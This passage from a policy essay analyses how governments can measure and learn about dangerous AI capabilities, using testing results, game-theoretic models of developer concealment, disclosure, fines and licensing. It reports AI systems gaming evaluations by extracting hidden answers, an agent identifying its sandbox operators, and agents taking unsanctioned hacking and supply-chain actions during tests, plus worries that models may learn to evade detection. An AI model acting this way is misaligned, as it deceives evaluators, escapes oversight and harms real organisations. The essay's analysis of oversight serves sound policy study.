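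The results depend on the testers' choices too. Most tests limit the computing power a model can use on a task, and AISI found that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and how fast the best models seem to be improving. In July it reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It had also put an AI agent in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to reveal little about the outside world. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute and one of its human operators. A model that can do this may also be able to tell when a government is testing it.

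Testing can itself cause harm. In a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But AISI had given the agents live internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that customers could not buy either model in the configuration tested. Realistic tests are more informative but make an accident more likely, so a government that wants them has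 to pay for containment as well.

### One model, three measurements

The nonprofit METR found GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

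GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how the testers treated such attempts (METR, 2026).

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
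|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Counting a copied answer as a success credits the model with work it hasn't shown it can do, but counting it as a failure ignores that the model might have managed without cheating. Leaving the attempts out removes several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. Finding a way to the hidden answers is also a relevant skill for a government worried about hacking. If a law restricted models with a time horizon above 100 hours, the scoring convention would decide whether it covered this model. A fixed rule would have to settle such conventions in advance.

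METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI itself had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says that this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that drew on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A state institute with a legal right of access would not have to accept such terms.

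Good behaviour can also be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to evade detection. METR added that ordinary pre-release tests cannot settle whether they have, and that finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

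OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, shows why this matters. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. It acknowledged that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. In September, AISI found that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks*, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true, because writing code for colleagues is very different from attacking a simulated network. A government that had seen only OpenAI's figures would have had a more favourable view of Astra's behaviour.

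Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, give a more general reason for caution. A reassuring test result is informative only if testers have thought of every important way the system could do harm, chosen tasks that any dangerous system would be able to do, and gotten the system to show its full ability. Experts might be able to justify assuming that these conditions hold for misuse by criminals, whose methods they can study. Barnett and Thiergart currently see no way to justify this for a system acting on its own, which might find ways to cause harm that no tester considered.

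Under this proposal, testing would continue, but the results would not be accepted as proof of safety. Developers would have to publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and development would stop if the defence were inadequate. This standard is much stricter than most proposals for better testing. It also limits what investment in testing alone can achieve, because some of the missing knowledge is scientific and a larger testing budget would not supply it quickly.

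### Which errors are worth paying to fix

The running example can help compare investments. In the version where concealment costs 6, the starting losses are 5.0 per system under discretion and 3.68 under the best commitment. Suppose the government can afford one improvement to its evidence. The first column of losses assumes a passive developer and a government that acts on every alarm.

| Improvement | Passive developer | Discretion | Best commitment |
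|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.80 | 5.0 | 3.68 |
| Catch 50% of concealed dangerous systems instead of 30% | 2.80 | 2.38 | 1.67 |
| Catch 90% of unconcealed dangerous systems instead of 80% | 2.30 | 5.0 | 3.65 |
| Cut false alarms from 20% to 15% | 2.35 | 4.85 | 3.41 |

Catching concealed systems is by far the best investment once developers react. An adviser who ignored their reactions would see no value in it and would recommend the more sensitive test instead.

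Better intelligence removes the incentive to conceal. If the government acts on five alarms in six, the owner of a dangerous system expects to lose 14.3 by concealing it and 13.3 by taking precautions. The losses in the example are then the same as when hiding was hard, 2.38 and 1.67. Good intelligence partly replaces commitment, though commitment would still reduce the loss further. A government with discretion that can detect concealed dangers does better than one that keeps its promises perfectly but often misses those dangers.

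The more sensitive test has almost no value because it gives developers more reason to hide their capabilities. When the government responds at its discretion, the share who hide them rises from 88% to 90%, which cancels the improvement. A government that commits to a response rate in advance has to lower it from 60% to 50% to keep developers candid, so its loss falls by only 0.03.

Reducing false alarms helps a little more. Under discretion, every owner of a dangerous system still conceals it, but 30 of the 165 alarms from 1,000 systems are now genuine, which is just enough to make acting on all of them worthwhile. The improvement reduces the loss by 0.15 under discretion and by 0.27 under commitment, so the government gains more from this kind of intelligence if it can also commit.

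These differences show that a government should pay at most 2.62 per system under discretion, and 2.01 under commitment, to catch half of concealed systems. But the benefit appears suddenly, once the detection rate is high enough. If the government caught only 35%, the losses would still be 5.0 under discretion and 3.53 under commitment. A committed government has to catch 40% before precaution becomes the better choice for owners, and a government with discretion has to catch more than 44% to get the full benefit. A half-funded inspectorate might therefore achieve very little.

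The order of spending matters too. Once the government catches half of concealed systems, raising detection of unconcealed ones to 90% does help, reducing the loss under discretion from 2.38 to 2.13. The ranking also depends on how much improvement the money buys. If the government could cut false alarms to 10%, a fixed response to every alarm would leave owners equally well off whether they took precautions or concealed their systems. If they then took precautions, the loss would fall to 1.0.

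Secret intelligence collection can catch developers that cheat, but it deters cheating only if developers suspect that the government is good at it. Suppose the government acts on every alarm and secretly learns to catch half of concealed systems. Developers who still expect it to catch 30% go on hiding their systems, and society loses 4.3 per system. If they know and believe the new figure, they take precautions and the loss falls to 2.0. A regulator may therefore gain from demonstrating its abilities, for example by publishing a case in which it caught a concealed danger, without revealing its exact method.

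### When more information hurts

Better information can increase the loss. Suppose a committed government improves its test to catch 90% of unconcealed dangerous systems but continues to act on 60% of alarms. Owners start to conceal dangerous systems, and the loss rises from 3.68 under the old test to 5.18.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem in AI systems that advise users, but the logic is general. In one example, a defender faces one of two equally likely situations and can guess which it is or decline to guess. At the same time, an attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. Each cell of the table lists the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

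| Defender | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without more information, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines to guess. The attacker expects this and plays R, which gives the defender 3. Now suppose an adviser can privately tell the defender the answer. The defender will guess correctly, so the attacker, who knows about the adviser, switches to L, and the defender gets only 2. Learning the answer always helps the defender once the attacker has moved, but the defender ends up worse off because the attacker knows in advance that the defender will learn it.

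Public information can do more damage. In another example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who can't tell which makes a minor attack that leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. An adviser that can prove the defender's strength will do so whenever the defender is strong. The attacker then leaves strong defenders alone, but takes the adviser's silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff drops to −3.5. Something similar could happen if a government published a list of hospitals that had passed a security test, since attackers would learn which ones had not.

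In both examples, the defender would avoid the loss if the adviser could commit in advance to revealing nothing. Mattsson and colleagues prove only that such games exist, so their results do not show that information is usually harmful. But an agency should consider how others will change their behaviour once they know what it can find out.

Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, describes a way in which monitoring can encourage risk. Two groups of producers can specialise in different directions, which exposes outside households to risks they cannot insure. The government charges producers for the difference between them. It can also pay to monitor which way each group has gone, and later direct a public service to the group that needs it. In equilibrium,

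*qa* = ε − *qr* + μ*f*(*a*τ)

where *a* measures how far the groups have specialised, *r* is the charge, τ is the precision of the monitoring, and *q* is the share of dealings that take place between the groups. The term ε is the producers' own incentive to specialise, and μ is how much the expected service adds to it. The function *f* rises with the quality of the government's information. At a fixed charge, more precise monitoring therefore leads to more of the risky activity, because producers expect better help afterward. The flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's paper suggests a simple comparison: better flood forecasts make it more attractive to live there.

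Monitoring need not lower welfare, because the help is valuable and the government can raise the charge. Jaag shows that the best policy can jump between a high charge with no monitoring and a lower charge with monitoring, so the government should choose the two together. The model isn't about AI, but there is a plausible parallel. If agencies became very good at spotting AI incidents and repairing the damage, developers might release riskier systems, and the limits on release would need to tighten at the same time.

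Jaag also finds that random audits can make companies report truthfully, but only if the government commits to them beforehand. Otherwise, a regulator that expects honest reports has no reason to pay to check them. Even a government that puts intelligence first may therefore need to commit in advance to keep gathering it.

### Hidden weapons programmes

Governments have long tried to learn about dangerous capabilities that others would prefer to hide. Political scientists and economists have modelled this problem for weapons.

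In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro consider a state that can invest in weapons, such as a nuclear programme, that would shift the balance of power. A rival can attack before the weapons are ready. If the rival can see the investment, its threat to attack is credible, so the state does not invest and peace holds. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to build the weapons in secret and reveal them only once they are ready. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

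The running example has the same structure. If the government had a test that made no errors and nobody could fool, it would want to act on every alarm, so owners would take precautions and society's loss would be zero even under discretion. With an imperfect test, the government sometimes restricts safe systems. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit a state that is not arming. The threat of an effective war leaves few states arming, so a larger share of the wars are mistaken.

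In *Arms, Intelligence, and War* (2012), Arena and Wolford find that intelligence can raise the risk of war as well as lower it. They study a state that can arm in secret and an opponent that gathers imperfect intelligence before the two bargain. A report that the state is unarmed encourages the opponent to demand more, and if the report is wrong, the state may fight. A clean test result could similarly encourage a regulator to let an AI system spread quickly, which would increase the harm from any danger the test missed.

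Inspections can also affect whether a state arms at all. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), Baliga and Sjöström describe a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse to let inspectors in. Refusing leaves a stronger rival unsure whether the state is armed, which gives the state some protection without the expense of building weapons. Ambiguity can therefore reduce proliferation, although the uncertainty harms the stronger power. If inspectors could always get in, a state without weapons could not hide that it was unarmed and would have more reason to acquire them.

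This argument applies poorly to a company. The small power benefits when others suspect it is dangerous, whereas an AI developer wants its government to believe its systems are safe. The developer might like investors to think its systems are extremely powerful, but that gives it a reason to boast in public and little reason to turn inspectors away.

Domestic law also gives a government options that it lacks against a rival state. The government can make inspection a condition of doing business and punish a refusal, whatever an inspection would have found. It can also act on weaker evidence, because delaying a release for a month does far less harm than a war and is easier to reverse. Employees who report a danger can ask a court to protect them, while a scientist who reports one from inside a foreign weapons programme may risk prison or worse.

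Unlike a state that deliberately builds a bomb, an AI company also may not know what an inspector will find. OpenAI, for example, did not know at first about the Medicare breach. An inspector who finds that kind of problem may be telling the company something it wants to know. The government and the developer share an interest in discovering accidents, even if they later disagree about the response.

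The weapons models fit foreign developers better, because a government can't order them to open their logs. It can test a foreign model it has access to, as AISI and its American counterpart did with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. They found that it trailed the leading American models on cyber ability. If a foreign developer keeps a model private, the government has to rely on secret intelligence collection, a treaty or whatever the developer's own government chooses to share.

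## The case for relying on what developers disclose

A government could save much of the expense of investigating AI capabilities if developers disclosed what they know. Developers have reasons to withhold bad news, but economists have shown that a listener can sometimes learn a good deal from an interested party, even from what that party leaves out. How much a government can learn from disclosure depends mainly on whether anyone can check the developer's statements and whether the developer has looked for the answer.

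### Talk, costly signals and proof

*Cheap talk* is communication that carries no direct expense or penalty for the speaker and that the listener cannot check. In Crawford and Sobel's standard 1982 model, an informed party sends a message to someone who then makes a decision that affects them both. The message can carry some information if the two want roughly similar decisions, but none if the speaker wants the same decision whatever the truth. In the running example, every developer wants the government to allow its system, so each would say "our system is safe" whether or not it was, and officials should ignore the claim.

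Statements can be more credible when they carry a cost. *Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of *costly signal*. A company *ties its hands* when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. It accepts *sunk costs* when it spends money from the start, for example on testing facilities. *Installment costs* come later, such as those of continuing checks on AI systems. *Reducible costs* come up front but can be recovered over time, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

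A signal that requires a sacrifice is convincing only if the listener believes a bluffer would not have made that sacrifice. If delaying a release hurts careful and careless developers equally and earns them the same praise, the delay does not help anyone tell them apart. CSET adds that companies and governments may view these sacrifices differently, so one side may miss a sacrifice the other thinks is obvious.

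*Verifiable evidence* is information that a developer can withhold but not fake. A test log that an outside auditor can authenticate would qualify, as would a working attack on a piece of software. Officials can also learn something when a developer doesn't disclose this kind of evidence.

### What silence reveals

Suppose every developer holds an authenticated safety score between 0 and 100, and the government treats any developer that stays silent as average. Developers with above-average scores will publish them. The average among those still silent then falls, so the best of them will publish too, and so on until only the developer with the worst score has no reason to publish. Economists call this *unravelling*. Grossman and Milgrom each described it in 1981, using the example of a seller who can hide facts about a product but cannot misreport them. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and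 Perry, 2017) points out that the argument requires everyone to know that the seller is fully informed.

On this reasoning, officials should treat a developer's silence about a known fault as bad news. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant launched in February 2023 that sometimes behaved erratically. Microsoft never published a report on this behaviour. Users had already seen it, so the silence mostly concerned its causes, which Microsoft presumably knew more about than anyone else.

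The inference is weaker when a company may truly not know. Dye made this point in 1985, and Hart and colleagues explain it with a professor negotiating a salary with a dean who wants to pay what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The remaining quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Professors with good news show it and earn 90. Those with bad news keep quiet, and the dean pays 50, the group's average value, to everyone who shows nothing. Professors with bad news therefore gain 20 because the dean can't distinguish them from professors who have no evidence.

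For nearly eight weeks in 2026, OpenAI did not yet know of the Medicare breach, so it was in the position of the professor with no evidence. Nobody could have inferred the breach from the company's silence during those weeks.

In the running example, suppose developers run the test in private, cannot tamper with it, and can either show the government a clean result or say nothing. Some of them have no result to show, and their ignorance can quickly weaken the inference the government draws from silence.

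| Developers with no result | Chance that a silent developer's system is dangerous | Best response to silence | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | Restrict | 2.80 |
| 20% | 21% | Restrict | 4.04 |
| 50% | 14% | Allow | 5.00 |

If every developer has a test result, the government can treat a developer's silence as equivalent to an alarm. Once more than about 35% of developers have no result, restricting those that stay silent does more harm than good, and the loss is the same as if the government had no test.

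Developers can also choose not to investigate their systems' capabilities. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) studied sellers who decide whether to pay for information about their own product. Buyers don't know what that information would cost a particular seller, so they can't tell whether a silent seller found bad news or never investigated.

Suppose, for this variation only, that developers do not know whether their systems are dangerous unless they run a test. Two very different equilibria are then possible. If nobody runs the test, a silent developer's system has only a 10% chance of being dangerous, so officials allow it and developers have no reason to test. If everybody runs the test, officials infer that a silent developer's test raised an alarm, and they restrict that developer. Testing is then worth 14.8 to a developer, because it has a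 74% chance of producing a clean result, which saves the developer 20. As long as the test costs less than 14.8, both equilibria are stable. A law that restricted every developer without a clean result would rule out the equilibrium in which nobody tests.

### When advance promises add nothing

When the evidence already exists and developers can only withhold it, a government may gain nothing by committing to a response in advance. Hart and colleagues study what they call *evidence games*, in which an agent decides how much of its evidence to show and a *principal* then chooses a reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, a principal who waits for the evidence gets the same result as one who announces a binding reward policy beforehand.

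In the professor's case, for example, the best policy the dean could announce is to pay 50 both to professors with bad news and to those with no evidence, which is also what the dean would pay without any announcement. Promising more to professors who reveal bad news than to those who show nothing might get them to reveal it, but the dean would then be paying more to the professors who are worth less, since those with bad news are worth 30 and those with no evidence are worth 60.

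The theorem has four main conditions:

- The agent always wants a higher reward, whatever the evidence shows.
- For any belief about the agent, one reward suits the principal best, and the principal's payoff falls steadily as the reward moves away from it in either direction.
- The agent can show everything it has, or pretend to have less, but cannot invent evidence. If *L*(*t*) is the set of types that an agent of type *t* can present itself as, then *t* belongs to *L*(*t*), and if *s* is in *L*(*t*) and *r* is in *L*(*s*), then *r* is in *L*(*t*).
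- The whole truth has a slight advantage. An agent that would do equally well either way tells all of it, and there is a tiny chance that any agent does so regardless.

The first condition matters, as another example by Hart and colleagues shows. Half the professors have bad news and are worth 30, and the rest have no evidence and are worth 60. Here, though, those with bad news want a salary close to 50, because a higher one brings duties they dislike. If the dean cannot commit to salaries in advance, nobody reveals anything and everyone earns 45. A dean who can commit does better by promising 30 for bad news and 70 for no evidence. Professors with bad news are then willing to show it, and the dean overpays the others by only 10. He has to commit because he would otherwise want to pay 60 to professors who show no evidence.

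Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to remain silent in criminal trials. In the United States, a jury may not hold a defendant's silence against them. They argue that courts should let juries do so, because the best policy a court could commit to would also count silence against the defendant. A regulator could likewise draw conclusions from a developer's silence without a special rule.

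The result also holds in the version of the running example where developers can only withhold alarms. To persuade a developer to reveal an alarm, the government would have to treat revealed alarms no more harshly than silence, even though a revealed alarm is the worse sign. The government can do no better than to decide how to respond when the time comes. In this example it chooses between two actions rather than along a scale, but work by Glazer and Rubinstein from 2004 and 2006, which Hart and colleagues build on, covers such choices.

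The original running example fails the conditions in two ways. A developer can pay 6 to make a dangerous system more likely to pass, so a clean result no longer proves the system is safe. It can also pay 10 to make the system safe, whereas an agent in an evidence game has a fixed type. Developers make both choices before the government acts, so a believable promise from the government can influence both choices. This is why commitment reduced the loss from 5.0 to 3.68 when concealment was cheap. The value of commitment therefore depends largely on whether developers can tamper with evidence or only withhold it. Authenticated logs and tests that developers can't predict would move AI regulation closer to the case where officials can safely wait.

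### Fines for hiding and milder terms for candour

Where developers can tamper, the government can make tampering more expensive through fines. Suppose investigators eventually catch 15% of concealers, perhaps with a whistleblower's help, and fine each one 20. The expected fine is 3, which raises the cost of concealment from 6 to 9. Owners of dangerous systems then prefer precaution, as they did in the version where hiding was harder.

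The government can instead reward candour. Suppose a restricted developer loses only 15 if it was candid, for example because officials help it fix the fault and return to market sooner, but loses the full 20 if it concealed the danger and its system still raised an alarm. The table shows what the owner of a dangerous system expects to lose if the government acts on every alarm.

| Policy | Doing nothing | Concealment | Precaution | Society's loss |
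|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | 16 | 12 | 14 | 5.3 |
| Fine of 20 for 15% of concealers | 16 | 15 | 14 | 2.0 |
| Milder terms for candid developers | 12 | 12 | 13 | 2.8 |
| Both | 12 | 15 | 13 | 2.8 |

With milder terms, the owner is equally well off hiding the danger or leaving it visible. If the owner then hides nothing, the test works as intended and the loss is 2.8. This assumes that the milder terms protect society just as well, that officials keep their promise, and that they can tell who has been candid. If owners who hid the danger also received the milder terms, they would lose only 10.5 by hiding it, and the government would face the same problem as before.

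The last row shows the danger of combining the two without adjusting the discount. A fine alone leads owners to make their systems safe. Adding the discount makes it cheap to own a dangerous system openly, so owners stop taking precautions and the loss rises again. A smaller discount, to 17, would avoid this.

Fines also have to fall on the right companies. If the government wrongly fined 5% of developers that had hidden nothing, precaution would cost an owner 15, the same as concealment, and would lose its advantage. Companies that did not know about a capability are harder to deal with. If the law punishes only those that hid what they knew, companies have a reason to know less. Regulators would probably also have to penalise companies for failing to run reasonable tests, and would then have to decide which tests are reasonable.

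Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) sets out the general principle of leniency that people who report themselves should pay about as much as they would expect to lose by keeping quiet. If the fine is 20 and the chance of detection is 15%, someone who confesses should pay slightly less than 3. Breaking the rule is then no more attractive than before, but the authorities do not need to investigate those who come forward. The discount in the running example follows the same principle, since owners expect to lose 12 whether or not they are candid. Like any promise of leniency, the discount is open to time inconsistency.

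### Menus and bets

A government can also try to learn what developers know by letting them choose between sets of rules. The Harvard economist Fryer argued for this in a Wall Street Journal article, *The Economics of Regulating AI* (2026). Regulators often cannot observe a company's costs, motives or daily behaviour, and the company acts strategically because it knows this.

A summary on aritang, a personal website, describes a scheme that lets companies choose between two tracks. On the first, a company accepts full transparency to a certified auditor in exchange for lighter rules. On the second, it need not be transparent but is strictly liable for harm, with penalties set to match the cost to society. A safe company should have little to lose from the audit, while a risky one should fear it and choose liability. The regulator could then infer from a company's choice which kind it is.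 According to the summary, uniform rules such as the EU's AI Act produce paperwork but do not reveal which companies are risky.

The idea depends heavily on the accuracy of the audit. With the error rates in the running example, a safe system has a one in five chance of failing the audit. Its owner expects to cause no harm, so would choose liability instead. The owner of a dangerous system would face a bill of 50 under liability and would rather spend 10 on making the system safe. Strict liability would then solve the problem without the menu, but only if a company could pay for the damage and correctly judged the danger. According to the summary, some companies, especially start-ups still learning about their own systems, do not know whether their systems are safe or dangerous.

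Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose something closer to a bet. A company pays an entry fee *C* and picks a licence π from a published list. The licence sets the highest price at which the company may sell its service, depending on evidence *Z* from tests of that service. The regulator writes the list so that

E[π(*Z*)] ≤ *C* for every licence, if the company does not comply

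E[π(*Z*)] > *C* for at least one licence, if it does

A company that knows its model falls short therefore expects to lose money and stays out. The regulator does not need to see inside the model or rely on any single test result to decide the matter.

In the running example, the fee might be 10, and a licence might let a company earn 30 after a clean result and nothing after an alarm. The owner of a safe system would expect to earn 24 and the owner of a dangerous one only 6, so only the first would enter. But if the owner of the dangerous system concealed the danger, it would expect to earn 21, or 15 after the cost of hiding, and would enter too. The regulator could keep it out by lowering the earnings allowed after a clean result to 22. It would then expect 9.4 after the cost of hiding, which is less than the fee, while the owner of a safe system would expect 17.6 and still enter.

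Singh and colleagues prove that the regulator can write a suitable list of licences exactly when the distributions of evidence that break the rule form a closed and convex set. Convex means that any random mixture of two failing models also fails. Many sensible rules do not meet this condition. Suppose a rule lets a service comply with at most 5% of dangerous hacking requests and at most 5% of dangerous biology requests. One model complies with 8% of the hacking requests and none of the biology requests, and a second does the reverse. Both fail, but a company that sends each request to one of them at random complies with 4% in each category and passes, though neither model has improved. Checklists often have this flaw. A regulator can prevent this by forbidding every such mixture, but it will then turn away some companies that comply with the original rule.

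The bet works only on developers that know how their models will do on the test and care about the expected profit. A developer may accept a bad bet to gain an advantage over a rival, or because a government is paying its losses. The licences also provide no information about dangers the test does not measure.

### OpenAI's warnings about Astra

In August and September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed bad news about one of its own models. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had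 reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August and reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI had restarted the large run four days earlier and planned to release Astra soon with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

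| What OpenAI reported | What it cost the company | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws | Stricter safeguards under its own policy | Examine the flaws, or test the model |
| It paused some training for two weeks | Delay | Inspect computing records |
| Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers | A continuing expense | Inspect computing records |
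| Only a small group would get advanced hacking help at first | Lost or postponed sales | Try the public version |
| Astra stayed within its permitted limits in tests | Nothing directly | Repeat the tests without the usual safeguards |

In CSET's terms, the public rating tied OpenAI's hands to some extent, the pause was a sunk cost, and the monitoring was an installment cost. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But most of these costs were visible only inside the company, so outsiders had to rely on its account of them, which is cheap talk unless it is verified.

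The warning was also useful to OpenAI, because calling a model dangerously good at hacking advertises its ability to customers and investors. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) noted that AI companies had issued warnings for years while their business grew enormously. A sceptic could reasonably have wondered whether a company with a less impressive model might have made the same announcement.

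A better answer to the sceptic is evidence that outsiders can check. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, and OpenAI began disclosing them to V8's maintainers. A company cannot fake such a flaw, because the maintainers can check whether it exists. But they would still have to trust OpenAI's word that the model found it without a person's help.

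The UK's AI Security Institute later supplied outside confirmation. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A set-up error had given both Astra models more initial access than the testers intended, though no login details, and the models ran without the protections in the public versions. Even so, the result fits OpenAI's August claims much better than it fits the idea of a marketing exercise.

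OpenAI's claims about Astra's good behaviour were harder to support. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but the unsanctioned supply-chain attacks that the British institute saw in its simulations later that month were evidence against that claim. Although a developer can prove that a model is able to do something by showing it once, no number of clean tests can prove that the model will never do it. Even 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true attempt rate of about 3%.

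Disclosure is more convincing as evidence of dangerous abilities than of safety, but developers mostly want to prove safety. OpenAI said in August that it would work with relevant agencies, but its September post included no results from government testers. Its most believable statements were perhaps the admissions that brought it no credit, such as that its monitoring had not previously covered all training runs in which models used tools.

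### Why rivals discount a true warning

A developer's warning may need to persuade other developers as well as governments, and those developers have reason to be suspicious when a competitor asks them to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies two AI companies that each have a private early warning system. Each decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

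The model leads to what the paper calls a *hysteresis trap*. Hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed. Each company fears losing its place in the race, so it will act only at a very high level of risk, and even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. Disclosure does not necessarily help, because if a company shares only the evidence that makes a danger look severe, its rival learns to distrust all shared evidence. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify them itself.

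In the running example, a rival that hears of a genuine alarm should raise its estimate of the danger from 10% to 31%. If the company also claims an alarm in half of the cases where it had none, the estimate rises only to 14%, below the one in six (about 17%) at which the government would act. Once the company claims an alarm in more than about 35% of the cases without one, its warnings no longer raise the estimate enough for the government to act, even though real alarms are as informative as before.

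In issue 468 of *Import AI*, his newsletter on AI research, Clark (2026) describes another model of two racing companies in which trust matters even more. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. High trust makes endless racing unlikely. Stopping also becomes self-enforcing once each company can detect quickly enough whether the other has stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that the longer a company can hide a new ability from its rival, the more it gains by breaking an agreement on pace. Prompt disclosure of internal models would shorten that period if rivals believed it.

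A warning may fail to slow a race even if everyone believes it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race and finds that even a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it changed what the companies stood to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to impose liability. If each company rated its own chances above its rival's, the disaster could speed the race up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar view of competition between countries in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. Someone who holds that view could accept OpenAI's evidence and still reject slowing down.

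### Advice from companies with something to lose

Regulators who cannot judge a technology themselves often ask several companies, hoping competition will bring out the truth. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, shows how this can go wrong. In its model, a regulator decides whether to approve an innovation, and *n* companies know how good each company's product would be. The best product takes the whole market. One company, the incumbent, already earns money from the existing technology, while the others earn nothing unless the regulator approves the new one.

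A newcomer that expects to win the market will recommend approval even if the innovation harms society, so the regulator learns little from its advice. The incumbent's advice is more informative because the incumbent also has something to lose. It recommends approval only if the innovation would beat the existing technology and the incumbent itself would win the new market. But each of the *n* companies is equally likely to have the best new product, so the chance that the incumbent recommends approval is at most 1/*n*, or one in ten with ten companies. As the number of companies grows, the regulator therefore learns less from the incumbent's objections about whether the innovation is harmful. If the regulator is concerned mainly with avoiding harm, the chance of approval approaches zero.

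Callander and Li illustrate this with FM radio. In the 1930s, RCA, the dominant American broadcaster, told the regulator that FM would interfere with AM stations and with television. The regulator could not test these claims, and it heavily restricted FM, which delayed it by well over a decade. In their model, a regulator can end up in this position without being corrupt or captured, just by listening to the only company whose advice is useful.

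They suggest several ways to ease the problem. The regulator can delay competition in the new market, so that the incumbent expects to profit from the innovation for a while and has more reason to recommend it. More competition in the existing market also helps, because it makes the incumbent's information less important. A takeover can help by giving the incumbent a different stake in the outcome. None of these removes the conflict completely, and the first would be uncomfortable in AI because it would mean protecting the companies already ahead.

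The comparison with AI is imperfect because the leading developers are often both incumbents and innovators. A company might warn honestly about dangerous abilities in the next generation of models and also benefit if strict rules slow its challengers down. Callander and Li also limit their argument to cheap talk and exclude innovations where companies can show the regulator hard evidence, so their model doesn't cover a developer that hands over a working exploit. A developer that warns, without evidence, of what its competitors' future systems might do is much closer to RCA's position.

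## Whether firm responses bring precaution or concealment

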